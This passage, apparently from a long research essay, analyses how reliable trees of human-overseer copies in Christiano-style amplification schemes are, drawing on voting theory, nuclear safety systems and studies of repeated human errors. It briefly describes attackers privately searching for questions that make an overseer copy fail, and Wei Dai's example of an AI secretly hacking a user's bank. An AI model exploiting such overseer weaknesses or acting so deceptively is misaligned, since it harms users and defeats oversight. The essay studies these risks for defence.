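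Refusing the question is a cleaner remedy, because a filter outside the overseer can block the questions on a list without changing the answers to other questions. But a copy who asks a blocked question now gets a refusal instead of an answer, so the tests have to cover how copies respond to refusals.

A list that contains only exact wordings is also easy to evade, because the same misleading argument can be reworded slightly. A low-bandwidth overseer doesn't have this problem, because the table already has an entry for every wording they could read, and someone can correct a bad entry without changing the others.

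### Attackers can search too

An enemy can also search for the failing questions, since they are the same for the enemy as for the testers. The commenter who criticised Udell's rulebook asked whether he was assuming no hostile AI systems outside the tree. Such a system could search for a message that looks innocent but leads some copy inside the tree to produce an adversarial question. Udell replied that he had pictured a world without AI-assisted adversaries who had access to the tree, and that he meant to protect the tree only from inputs it might come across in its own research.

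The 3/n limit holds only if questions are drawn at random, which is a large assumption because an attacker can choose the question. If 300 of 10¹⁰ possible questions cause failures, a random question is almost certainly safe, but an attacker who knows one of the 300 can use it every time, so defenders need to find all of them. Attackers with their own copy of the overseer, or of the model that imitates the overseer, could look for such a question in private and test it before sending it.

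A complete check removes this advantage because it leaves no failing question for an attacker to find, at least among the inputs to a single copy. This is a strong reason to keep the set of inputs small enough to check in full.

### What small inputs cost

People know many things they can't put into words. A translator may be able to use their French only by reading a whole sentence, so if no copy ever sees more than a few words, the copies lose much of that knowledge. Christiano accepted this and described the result as an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common questions and may end up translating with a dictionary.

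In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai replied that the loss would extend to understanding requests and being helpful. Ordinary language is full of ambiguities that only a fluent speaker notices. An overseer who sees language in fragments will unknowingly take things too literally and will have little sense of what the user would object to. In one of Wei Dai's examples, a user asks an AI system to make some money, and the system secretly hacks into the user's bank, unaware that this is against the user's morals.

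Christiano regarded the bank example as a failure of competence rather than good faith, and thought a competent system could probably avoid it. The distinction matters for his purposes because security amplification aims mainly to protect good faith. But for anyone relying on the tree, robbing a bank is a badly wrong answer whatever the motive. If small inputs prevent attacks but cause serious misunderstandings, the average failure rate could rise.

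Saunders suggested preparation might make up for some of the loss. A copy with 15 minutes may not notice an ambiguity, but a community of researchers with plenty of time could train the overseer to look for it. Wei Dai objected that people who follow such detailed instructions on tiny inputs are little more than "human transistors", and asked why the researchers wouldn't program the procedure into a computer. Christiano answered that the procedure might be far too slow to run directly, but iterated amplification could train a model to approximate it. He also thought people reading small inputs could still express much more than hand-written code.

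A little evidence suggests that small inputs can support large judgements. Christiano described playing three rounds of a game, inspired by Irving, in which two debaters disagree about what an image shows. They justify their claims with ever simpler ones, such as the angle at which two lines meet at a cat's ear, until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge can look at. Christiano believed that the honest debater can win quite easily. But this doesn't show that the same approach would work for a request with an unstated meaning, because such a request has nothing like a pixel for the judge to check.

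Saunders was unsure whether any input size would be both small enough to be safe and large enough to be useful. That uncertainty seems right, given how little anyone has tested small or large inputs.

### Pairing a checked overseer with an ordinary one

A simple, fully checked overseer could be useful even if they couldn't do the main work. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on no more than one in a thousand demands. The secondary system doesn't depend on software and is simple enough that it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby worked out how much protection a pair like this offers.

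Let a be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand. Let b be the probability that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If the simple system is perfect, the pair never fails. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex system does. The pair then fails only when the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect. Being imperfect is a property of the simple system as a whole, so it gives no information about whether the complex system will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

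P(both fail) ≤ a × b.

If a is one in a thousand and b is one in a hundred, the probability that the pair fails on a given demand is at most one in 100,000. Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary systems this way is invalid, because demands that are difficult for one tend to be difficult for the other.

The designers of both systems might still have misunderstood the same requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of such a shared fault, so the limit becomes roughly C + a × b. Guidance for British civil nuclear systems recommends setting C no lower than one in 100,000, which doubles the total in this example.

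This result could be applied to a tree by having an ordinary overseer answer each question and a fully checked one decide whether to let the answer through. Refusing to answer would correspond to shutting down the reactor. The checked overseer would need to be able to stop any bad answer without help from the ordinary one. This is demanding because the ordinary overseer's answers may be long, and the checked one reads only a few words at a time. Judging one answer might take a whole tree of lookups, in which case both that tree and the table behind it would have to be perfect.

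In the 2011 journal version of their paper, Littlewood and Rushby use "perfection" to mean only the absence of critical failures, so a checked overseer who sometimes refused a good answer could still count as perfect. But a single missed failure makes the overseer imperfect, and b is the probability that the people who checked the table missed at least one. If these people share the ordinary overseer's blind spots, C also rises. If the overseer is the only one who checks the table, the pair may be no safer than the overseer would be without the table.

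For a large tree, the main advantage is that a perfect check lets no bad answer through, however many questions there are. If b is 1 per cent and there are no common faults, the chance that any bad answer gets through is at most 1 per cent, whether the tree has a thousand nodes or ten million. The average for ten million nodes is still up to a hundred bad answers, but this average combines a 1 per cent chance of about ten thousand with a 99 per cent chance of none.

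## When failure is partly a matter of chance

The overseer will fail some questions only some of the time. A long, persuasive argument, for example, might fool them six times in ten, depending on whether the right objection happens to come to mind. Such a question doesn't clearly belong inside or outside the failure set, but treating it as an ordinary slip is a mistake, because most copies who receive it will fail.

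### How risky each question is

Software engineers have a theory for this. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied systems in which several teams each write a program to the same specification, without talking to one another, and the system uses the majority output. NASA published the work because it wanted very reliable flight-control software. Eckhardt and Lee defined θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x.

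The same definition works for repeated runs of one person. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen run of the overseer fails on question x. The average failure rate p is the mean of θ(x) over the question distribution.

Suppose two runs get the same question. Chance events in one have no bearing on the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over questions gives

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = p² + Var(θ),

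where X is a random question from the distribution, E is the average over such questions, and Var(θ) is the variance of θ(X), which measures how much the risk differs from one question to another. The second step is just the definition of variance. If the two runs failed independently, the answer would be p², so the variance is exactly the error that comes from assuming independence. It is zero only if θ(x) is the same for every question that ever comes up. For exact copies, θ is always 0 or 1, so θ² equals θ and the formula gives p, as it should.

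Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would give two tails with probability 0.25. The real figure is

0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26.

If one coin lands tails, the 0.6 condition is more likely to hold, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too, even though neither coin affects the other.

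The effect is small here because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together, but it can be very large when failures are rare and concentrated. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99 per cent of use and never causes a failure. On the other four, θ ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. A random program fails on a random input with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability of about 0.000034. The actual probability is 0.0037, which is 110 times as high. Once one program has failed, the other fails with probability 0.0037 / 0.0058, or about 64 per cent.

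A low failure rate is not evidence that failures are independent. If an overseer failed on three runs in ten regardless of the question, each copy would be very unreliable, but the failures would be independent and a large enough vote would remove them. Voting would not help if an overseer failed on only one in a million questions but every copy failed on the same questions.

The calculation assumes that two runs share only the question. Copies of the overseer made on the same bad Friday also share a mood, so for them θ(x) has to be the chance of failure on that Friday, which could be much higher than the overseer's usual chance.

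### The limit of a majority vote

Take an odd number N of copies, and let m = (N + 1)/2 be the smallest majority. The vote fails if at least m copies fail, so its average failure rate is

P_N = E[ Σ C(N, k) θ(X)ᵏ (1 − θ(X))ᴺ⁻ᵏ ], summing over k from m to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. With three copies this is the average of 3θ² − 2θ³, the triple-redundancy formula with θ in place of p. The order of the steps matters. Putting the average p into the formula, instead of averaging the formula over questions, brings back the assumption of independence.

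What a vote does to a single question depends on which side of one half its θ lies.

| Chance that one copy fails | Vote of 3 fails | Vote of 21 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.0001% |
| 40% | 35% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 83% |
| 90% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Below one half, extra voters push the failure rate down towards zero, though slowly if θ is close to one half. At 40 per cent, it takes about 130 copies to get the chance of a failed vote down to 1 per cent. Above one half, every extra voter makes things worse. As the number of voters grows without limit, the overall failure rate therefore approaches

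(share of questions with θ above ½) + ½ × (share with θ exactly ½).

If no question has a θ above one half, extra voters never hurt, and no vote can do better than this limit. Otherwise a smaller vote may do better than the limit, because adding voters makes failure more likely on the questions with θ above one half.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how θ varies in practice, so they tried several invented distributions. In the one they thought most realistic, no program fails on about 99 per cent of inputs, and θ never exceeds 0.1 on the rest. A single version fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. Using five versions cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas they would cut it by a factor of more than 100,000 if they failed independently. Reaching a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ takes 17 versions instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

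Their other examples are less encouraging. In one, some inputs have a θ of one half or more, and the failure rate can't fall below 5 × 10⁻⁶ however many versions there are. In another, seven versions beat any larger number, although even a very large vote is better than a single version. They also considered a case they called "perhaps highly unlikely", in which θ is 0.6 on every troublesome input, so voting makes failure more likely with any number of versions.

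A small example shows why there can be a best number of voters. Suppose four questions in a million have a θ of 0.1, one in a million has a θ of 0.6, and the rest are perfectly safe. A single copy then fails on one question in a million on average. Three copies reduce the rate to 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ and five to 7.2 × 10⁻⁷, because voting sharply reduces failures on the questions with a θ of 0.1. Adding more copies then gains little on those questions, while failure on the question with a θ of 0.6 keeps becoming more likely. The rate is back up to 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ with 21 copies, and with an unlimited number it returns to the single-copy rate of 10⁻⁶.

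Something similar happens when language models vote. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work in which the accuracy of a majority vote didn't steadily rise or fall with more calls to the model. The same explanation is given there, a mixture of easy and hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models, majority voting hurts on most hard science problems.

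Voting can do only limited harm. Each question with a θ above one half contributes more than half of its weight to p, so such questions can make up at most 2p of the distribution. Voting can therefore at most double the average failure rate, and a vote of three can raise it by at most an eighth (the worst case is a θ of 0.75). The possible gain is far larger, so I would guess that most designers should use voting anyway.

 

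No vote, however large, can remove the part of p that comes from questions with a θ of one half or more. In the small example that part is 6 × 10⁻⁷, and the best vote comes fairly close, at 7.2 × 10⁻⁷.

### What voting assumes about the questions

Voting is reliable when θ is below one half on every question. Computer scientists rely on this when they run a randomised algorithm several times and take the most common output. Such an algorithm is typically guaranteed to be right at least two thirds of the time on every input, not just on average, so the chance of a wrong majority shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

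Eckhardt and Lee prove that a weaker condition also ensures that voting helps on average, or at least does no harm. The condition is that, for any θ above one half, questions with that θ are no more common than questions with 1 − θ. For instance, questions with a θ around 0.6 must be no more common than questions with a θ around 0.4. The small example breaks this condition because it has a question at 0.6 and none at 0.4.

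Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter in 2019 that Christiano's plan for reliability amplification seems to need the probability of failure on any given input to be small. Shah also wrote, in a comment on the plan, that if an agent is very likely to fail on some questions, the scheme makes failure on those questions even more likely.

Christiano's definition of the problem excludes questions that reliably cause trouble and leaves them to security amplification. He assumed that each copy is sound on all inputs with probability 1 − ε and may be thoroughly bad otherwise, which keeps θ(x) at or below ε for every question. Shah wondered where any chance of failure would come from if no input could cause one. For a person, a rare bad day is a reasonable answer, but security amplification must then deal with all the persuasive arguments and tempting mistakes.

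*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that the threshold of one half applies to the worst case, in which all the wrong answers are identical. If they all differ, a correct answer that turns up only 20 per cent of the time can still win the vote. A careless overseer might make a different mistake on each run, and voting would then work even when θ is well above one half. A misleading argument is more likely to lead every run to the same wrong conclusion.

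Good answers can also differ, which can stop a group from doing better than a single agent. Shah's summary of Christiano's plan considers three agents who each propose an action and each have a small probability ε of being malign. The chance that exactly one is malign is about 3ε. If the two good agents propose different things and the group picks at random, it picks the malign proposal a third of the time, so the failure rate is still about ε. The group does better than a single agent only if the good agents can recognise good proposals more often than chance. Shah adds that a far more capable malign agent might persuade the others to accept its proposal. This is less of a concern with copies of one person, who are equally capable.

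### When one failure in ten is fixed

Suppose the overseer's average failure rate is p = 10⁻⁶, and a tenth of the failures are fixed. Every copy then fails on the same one in ten million questions. On all other questions, each copy fails by chance with probability 9 × 10⁻⁷.

If each copy fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and nine in ten of its failures are pure chance, two copies fail together with probability just over 10⁻⁷. Almost all of these joint failures are fixed ones, which every copy shares. The probability is about 100,000 times the 10⁻¹² that independence would predict.

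A vote among three copies reduces the failure rate from slips to 3 × (9 × 10⁻⁷)², or about 2.4 × 10⁻¹², but does not change the rate of fixed failures. The total therefore falls from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁷. A vote among a thousand copies would lower it by only a further few parts in 100,000.

In a tree where no question repeats, the chance of at least one failure reaches one half when the number of questions D satisfies (1 − p)ᴰ = ½, or D ≈ 0.69/p, where p is the chance of failure per question. This takes about 7 × 10⁵ questions without voting and about 7 × 10⁶ with a vote of three at every node. The gain depends almost entirely on the share of failures that are fixed rather than due to chance.

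| Share of failures that are fixed | Failure rate with a vote of 3 | Questions at which a failure is an even bet |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁵ |
| Half | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁶ |
| One in ten | 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁶ |
| One in a hundred | 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁷ |
| None | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10¹¹ |

The last two rows differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Even if only one failure in a hundred is fixed rather than random, fixed failures account for nearly all of those that survive the vote. Someone who had measured only p could not tell the two rows apart.

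Repeated questions make voting more valuable. The earlier tree has ten million nodes but only 100,000 distinct questions. Without voting, about nine slips would occur, so at least one failure is practically certain. With a vote of three at each node, slips almost disappear, and the tree fails only if one of the 100,000 questions is among the fixed failures. The chance of that is about 1 per cent.

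The one-in-ten share is invented. How often people repeat their own errors has to be measured, but some evidence from machines suggests that the share can be low. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software without keeping them exactly in step. The second copy kept the system running through 82 per cent of software failures, since many of these occurred only when the machine was in a particular state and the two copies were rarely in the same state. If the remaining 18 per cent are treated as failures that every copy would repeat, repetition could reduce failures by a factor of five or six at most.

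The Tandem figure is more relevant to copies from different days than to copies from one snapshot, because the difference in state protected the machines. It also comes from faults in operating software, which are not much like mistakes in reasoning.

### Demanding unanimity

An agreement check deals better with questions that nearly always cause failure. If k copies must all agree, a bad answer gets through only if every one of them fails, which has probability θᵏ at most. Suppose θ is 0.9. A vote of 21 copies would fail almost every time, but a check with 20 copies accepts a bad answer with probability

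0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

All the copies agree in 12 per cent of cases. In the other 88 per cent, at least one copy disagrees and the tree gets a refusal. Getting the rate of unanimous agreement below 1 per cent takes 44 copies, or 459 if θ is 0.99. If θ is 1, no number of copies is enough.

This changes the central example if the "fixed" failures aren't quite fixed. Suppose a tenth of p comes from questions with a θ of 0.9. A vote of three copies leaves a failure rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, slightly more than those questions contributed before. A check with 20 copies leaves about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, roughly an eighth of that. But if θ is exactly 1 on those questions, the check and the vote both leave 10⁻⁷, and the check uses nearly seven times as many copies.

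The other cost is refusals. A check refuses with probability

1 − θᵏ − (1 − θ)ᵏ,

which is roughly kθ when θ is tiny. With 20 copies and a slip rate of 9 × 10⁻⁷, a tree of ten million nodes would have about 180 refusals, which seems a small price. But the formula assumes that good answers always match. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of giving a good answer that looks different from the usual one, 20 copies refuse 18 per cent of the time, and the tree has 1.8 million refusals. A check this strict is practical only for questions with short, definite answers, or with a very good way of recognising equivalent ones.

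Eckhardt and Lee counted a detected disagreement as a failure, reasoning that nothing could safely take over from flight-control software in mid-air. A disagreement in a tree is usually less serious, because the copy who asked the question may be able to do without the answer, or a person outside the tree can look into it.

That copy must not keep asking until the check passes. At a θ of 0.9, 20 copies would agree on a bad answer after about eight attempts on average, and would almost never agree on a good one. Even at 0.6, the answer they eventually agreed on would be bad more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The same thing can happen by accident if the question comes up at many nodes. With 100 separate checks at a θ of 0.9, at least one is almost certain to let the bad answer through. A refusal therefore has to apply to the whole tree, which means saving refusals the way Ought suggested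 saving answers.

A less strict rule accepts an answer if, for example, more than 90 per cent of a large number of copies give it. With enough copies, bad answers are accepted only where θ is above 0.9, and the tree gives no answer to questions with a θ between 0.1 and 0.9. Raising the threshold rejects more bad answers but also more good ones, and no threshold helps with a question that every copy gets wrong.

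### Testing a question more than once

Chance also makes failing questions harder to find. A single test always exposes a question when θ is 1, but misses it 40 per cent of the time when θ is 0.6. When θ is small, testers need about 3/θ runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. The exact number is 29 runs at a θ of 0.1 and 299 at 0.01.

Repeating every test would take a very long time. The earlier search through 10⁸ questions, at 30 seconds each, took about 400 working years of the overseer's time. Running each question five times would take 2,000 years and catch 97 per cent of the questions with θ of one half. Looking for questions with θ of 0.01 would take around 120,000 years.

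Testers don't need to find the questions that copies rarely fail if the tree also uses votes. A vote of three reduces a 1 per cent chance of failure to 0.03 per cent, and a vote of five reduces it to 0.001 per cent. Voting makes failure more likely on questions that copies usually get wrong, but tests work best on those. The hardest questions to handle are those with a chance of failure near one half, where voting barely helps and a single test misses the problem about half the time.

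It takes less time to test every question once and repeat only the failures. In the central example, one pass through 10⁸ equally likely questions would turn up about 100 failures, roughly 90 slips and ten fixed failures. Repeating each of those 100 questions another five times takes about four hours of answering, and the fixed failures recur every time. The first pass still misses a tenth of any questions with a θ of 0.9.

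*Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) recommends splitting a budget of B model calls into about √B questions, each run about √B times. For 10⁸ calls, that means 10,000 questions with 10,000 runs each. But this split is meant for estimating how often a model disagrees with its own most common answer, and in a fixed failure the model never disagrees with itself. The split is also poorly suited to finding rare failures. If one question in ten million is a fixed failure, a sample of 10,000 questions has only a one in a thousand chance of including any.

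Repeats don't help to estimate p either. With m questions and n runs of each, the variance of the estimate is

[n × Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]] / B, where B = mn,

which is smallest when n is 1. Every run is better spent on a new question. The 3/n limit from a clean record also still holds when failures are partly chance, provided each test uses a new random question and a new run. Littlewood and colleagues give the equivalent for 99 per cent confidence, which takes about 4,600 clean tests to support a failure rate of one in 1,000 and 46,000 for one in 10,000. Engineers completed a test of this kind on the primary system at Sizewell B.

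However, one run per question can't show how much of p is fixed. Testers need at least two, because the share of questions on which both runs fail estimates p² + Var(θ). In the central example, both runs fail on one question in ten million, so testers would need tens of millions of pairs to see more than a few double failures. If they already have a list of failures from elsewhere, they can ask each question again and count how many failures recur.

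## How often one person repeats the same error

Forensic scientists have given people the same cases twice and counted how many of their errors recurred. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 fingerprint examiners about seven months after a first test. Examiners compare a print like those left at crime scenes with a clearer print from a known finger, then decide whether the two match, come from different fingers, or lack enough detail to tell.

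Each examiner in the retest received 25 pairs of prints from the first test, without being told they had seen them before. The researchers knew where every print came from, so they could measure how often examiners repeated their errors as well as their decisions.

The 72 examiners repeated about 90 per cent of their decisions on a retest, but a much smaller share of their errors. The most common error was a false negative, deciding that two prints from the same finger came from different fingers. Examiners made this error in 8.8 per cent of the relevant comparisons on the first test. The retest included 226 of these errors, and examiners repeated 68 of them, or 30 per cent. They correctly matched the prints in only 47 cases and reached no conclusion in the other 111.

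False positives, in which an examiner matches prints from different fingers, occurred in 0.1 per cent of comparisons. Examiners saw four of these comparisons again and repeated none of the errors. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because if examiners repeated half of their false positives, there would still be a one in 16 chance of seeing no repeats in four retests.

A second examiner would have repeated an estimated 19 per cent of the false negatives. If every decision that two prints came from different fingers needed confirmation, false negatives would get through in 2.7 per cent of comparisons when the same examiner checked them months later, and in 1.7 per cent when another examiner did. The rate would be about 0.8 per cent if errors were independent. The second examiner does better partly because some examiners make far more errors than others, so a randomly chosen replacement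 is likely to be more accurate than the one who made the error.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave the first test to 169 examiners and described it in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*. No two examiners made the same false positive error. Two examiners would both make a false negative error on an estimated 0.85 per cent of same-finger pairs, compared with 0.3 per cent if their errors were independent. These rates are lower than the 2012 rates partly because they include pairs that examiners rejected without comparing the prints.

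Examiners' changes of mind were concentrated on particular pairs. The retest included 389 same-finger pairs on which examiners had not made a false negative error the first time. Examiners in the first test had all agreed on whether 257 of these pairs matched. In the retest, at least one examiner changed that decision on two of those 257 pairs, compared with 44 of the other 132. Repeated false negatives were not highly concentrated on particular pairs, and an examiner's own rating of a pair's difficulty did not predict whether the error would recur. This suggests that many of the repeated errors were specific to the individual examiner, although a few pairs misled most examiners who saw them.

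### What a 30 per cent repeat rate implies

The share of errors that recur is E[θ²]/E[θ], which is the average of θ over failures rather than over questions. For the false negatives, this share is 0.30. E[θ²] is about 0.027 and p² is about 0.008, so the variance of θ is about 0.019. Differences in skill cause some of this variance, because θ depends on the examiner as well as the pair. In the first test, examiners' false negative rates had a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points. Taken at face value, that would account for less than a third of the variance, and Ulery and colleagues note that the measured spread is too large because each examiner saw a limited number of pairs.

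An average of 0.30 means that at most 60 per cent of the errors came from comparisons with a θ of one half or more, since a larger share would raise the average. A large enough vote would therefore remove at least 40 per cent of the errors. The average alone can't narrow this down much further, because very different patterns of θ produce the same repeat rate.

For example, the examiners might have had a θ of 1 on about 2.2 per cent of comparisons and about 0.07 on the rest, in which case a quarter of their errors would be fixed failures. Or they might have had a θ of 0.3 on about 29 per cent of comparisons and never failed on the rest, so that no errors would be fixed. Both patterns fit the error rate and the repeat rate, but they have very different consequences for voting.

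| | A quarter of errors fixed | No errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One answer fails | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Two answers both fail | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Vote of 3 fails | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| Vote of 21 fails | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Chance of a third failure after two | 84% | 30% |

A vote of three works better under the first pattern, and a vote of 21 works better under the second. The last row suggests that testing each person a third time on the questions they failed twice could distinguish the two patterns. The fingerprint study had only 68 repeated errors, so this third test would have been a small addition, and it would have been much more informative about large votes than the two existing tests are.

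### Pathologists

Medical studies often measure whether doctors repeat a diagnosis, but rarely whether they repeat a mistake. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) had pathologists from ten US states read the same skin biopsies twice, at least eight months apart. They did not tell the pathologists that the cases were the same. They sorted the diagnoses into five classes, from harmless moles to the more advanced invasive melanomas.

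The 118 pathologists who read glass slides both times assigned the same class on both readings in 67 per cent of cases. They repeated 83 per cent of diagnoses in the most serious class but only 35 per cent in the second class, which includes moderately abnormal moles. Two pathologists agreed with each other less often than one pathologist agreed with their own first reading, though agreement was also low in the same classes. The study deliberately included more difficult cases than pathologists usually see, so these figures would probably be higher in ordinary practice.

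The results also put a lower limit on repeated errors. A panel of three specialists supplied a reference diagnosis for each case. Pathologists matched the panel about 52 per cent of the time, when the accuracy in each class is weighted by its number of cases. They gave the same class both times on 67 per cent of cases but can have been right both times on at most 52 per cent, so they gave the same wrong class twice on at least 15 per cent. That is about three in ten of their wrong diagnoses, and the true share could be much higher.

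This calculation assumes that the 118 pathologists were about as accurate as the full group of 187 in the first round. It also treats the panel as correct, which is questionable for borderline cases. Some of these "repeated errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the panel.

Pathologists can also change their minds from one day to the next. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a worldwide course in which pathologists judged the same 15 lung cancer samples on two successive days. They reversed 4.1 per cent of their verdicts with one cut-off for a positive result and 8.6 per cent with another. Some of these reversals may be due to what they learned on the course.

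### Measuring noise inside the observer

Perception researchers have a standard way to separate chance from stable causes of error, called the double-pass method. A person judges a series of stimuli and later judges exactly the same stimuli again, often in a different order. Any inconsistency must come from inside the person, because the stimuli haven't changed.

Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri (2012), in *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?*, applied this method to 39 people who decided whether strings of letters were Dutch words. The 50th block repeated the 500 strings from the first. For most participants, several weeks and more than 20,000 other decisions separated the two blocks. Participants gave the same answer about 83 per cent of the time, and their consistency fell to near chance for the rarest words.

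The standard model for such data assumes that each stimulus produces an internal signal, that random noise adds to it, and that the person answers according to whether the total exceeds a threshold. The stimulus contributes the same amount each time, while the noise is different. Let s(x) be how far stimulus x lies on the correct side of the threshold before any noise, with a negative value meaning the wrong side. If the spread among stimuli of the same type is one unit and the noise has standard deviation γ, then

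θ(x) = Φ(−s(x)/γ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Diependaele and colleagues found a typical γ of about 0.6. At that value, a string one unit on the wrong side of the threshold has a θ of 0.95, and a string 0.2 units on the wrong side has a θ of 0.63. As γ approaches zero, θ approaches 0 or 1, as it is for exact copies. A very large vote has the same effect as removing the noise, so it fails on every string on the wrong side of the threshold.

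How much voting helps therefore depends heavily on γ. Suppose someone makes errors on 16 per cent of trials and has no bias towards either answer. If their γ is 0.6, this model implies that they repeat about 56 per cent of their errors, and that a vote among an unlimited number of their runs still fails 12 per cent of the time. Neri's earlier survey of perception experiments found an average γ of 1.35. At that γ and the same error rate, they would repeat about 31 per cent of their errors, and the vote would fail less than 5 per cent of the time. If two overseers fail equally often, the less consistent one is therefore the better choice for a tree that uses voting.

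### Averaging one person's guesses

In other studies, people estimate the same quantity more than once. Steegen et al. (2014) describe an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which people answered eight general knowledge questions and then unexpectedly had to give a second, different guess for each. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. Another group gave their second guesses three weeks later, and averaging improved their accuracy more.

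Steegen et al. repeated the experiment with Flemish psychology students and again found that averaging a person's two guesses helped. But Zwaan (2014), summarizing the results, notes that the improvement over the first guess was not significantly larger when the second guess came after a delay. *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* describes an informal reader survey in which averaging each person's two estimates of a distance reduced the average error only from 918 km to 916 km.

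Much better data come from competitions that a Dutch casino chain held in 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors guessed how many objects were in a large transparent container, and the closest guesses shared a prize of €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed nearly 1.2 million estimates from these competitions in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*. About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

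The paper splits the error of person i's jth guess, on a logarithmic scale, into three parts:

error = μ + uᵢ + vᵢⱼ.

Everyone shares μ. The second part, uᵢ, is a personal bias that affects all of one person's guesses, and vᵢⱼ is noise that changes with each guess. Averaging one person's guesses reduces only the noise, while averaging across people also reduces personal bias. If τ² is the variance of personal bias and σ² is the variance of the noise, then an unlimited number of guesses from one person is as good as

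1 + σ²/τ²

guesses from different people. After removing the effect of learning, van Dolder and van den Assem put this number between 1.46 and 1.57, so personal bias varies about twice as much as noise.

Averaging in a second guess from the same person reduces the squared error by about a third as much as averaging in a guess from another person. The reduction is σ²/2 for the same person and (σ² + τ²)/2 for another person, where σ² is the variance among one person's guesses and τ² is the variance in average error between people. Ten guesses from one person reduced the error less than one guess from each of two people.

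Waiting made a second guess more useful. The correlation between a person's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they entered both at once, but only about 0.5 when several weeks had passed. The part of the correlation that fades with time halved about every eight days. In the model above, the number of people that unlimited guesses from one person are worth is one divided by the full correlation, which gives 1.25 people at 0.8 and two at 0.5.

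These figures don't translate directly into θ, because an estimate can be wrong by any amount and the competition set no cut-off for failure. But they show that most of what distinguishes one person's error from another's persists across that person's repeated guesses.

### From retests to copies

Two tests that are months apart differ in more than chance. The person's mood, health and recent experience have changed, and these are exactly what copies from a single snapshot share. To allow for this, let θ(x, z) be the chance that the overseer fails on question x when in state z. If the two tests find the person in unrelated states, both fail with probability

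E_x[(E_z[θ(x, z)])²].

For two copies in the same state, the probability is

E_x[E_z[θ(x, z)²]].

Two copies in the same state are at least as likely to both get a case wrong as one person is to get it wrong on both a test and a retest. The difference between the two probabilities is the average variance across states of θ, the person's probability of error on a given case in a given state. A retest therefore tends to underestimate how often same-state copies fail together.

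Copies made on the same day can repeat an error much more often than one person retested months later. Suppose an overseer has bad days a third of the time and, on those days, fails a certain question with probability 0.9. On other days they never fail it. If they are retested months after a failure, they will fail again 30 per cent of the time, as in the fingerprint study. But if the copies all come from one bad day, each will fail 90 per cent of the time. If the copies came from many different days, the rate would return to 30 per cent, and a majority vote among many of them would almost always be correct.

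Some of the inconsistency appears within about a week. In the first fingerprint test, examiners sometimes saw the same crime-scene print twice, typically about a week apart. They repeated 92.2 per cent of their decisions about whether the print was good enough to support a match, compared with 89.7 per cent after seven months. Double-pass experiments can use much shorter gaps. In *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, the last 25 trials of each 50-trial block repeated the first 25 in a new order.

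Even a short gap between repeats doesn't isolate the noise that would remain between copies in the same state, because a person's state can change within a fraction of a second. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* links the consistency of people's answers to the phase of a brain rhythm just before they see the stimulus. Copies made from one snapshot would start at the same phase, so some of what a double-pass experiment counts as noise would be identical in all of them.

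Memory can push the retest figures in the other direction, because someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, while a copy has no earlier answer. This is unlikely to matter much after seven months of other fingerprint work, but it matters a great deal when a casino visitor enters two guesses at once. That visitor also has a reason to spread their guesses out, since they want at least one to win. The correlation of 0.8 is therefore a poor guide to how closely two copies would agree if neither knew the other's guess.

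Learning between tests makes errors less likely to recur. The fingerprint examiners didn't receive their results before the retest, and their overall false negative rate didn't change significantly, so learning probably had little effect on them. The casino players' later guesses improved, so van Dolder and van den Assem also analysed the guesses in random order.

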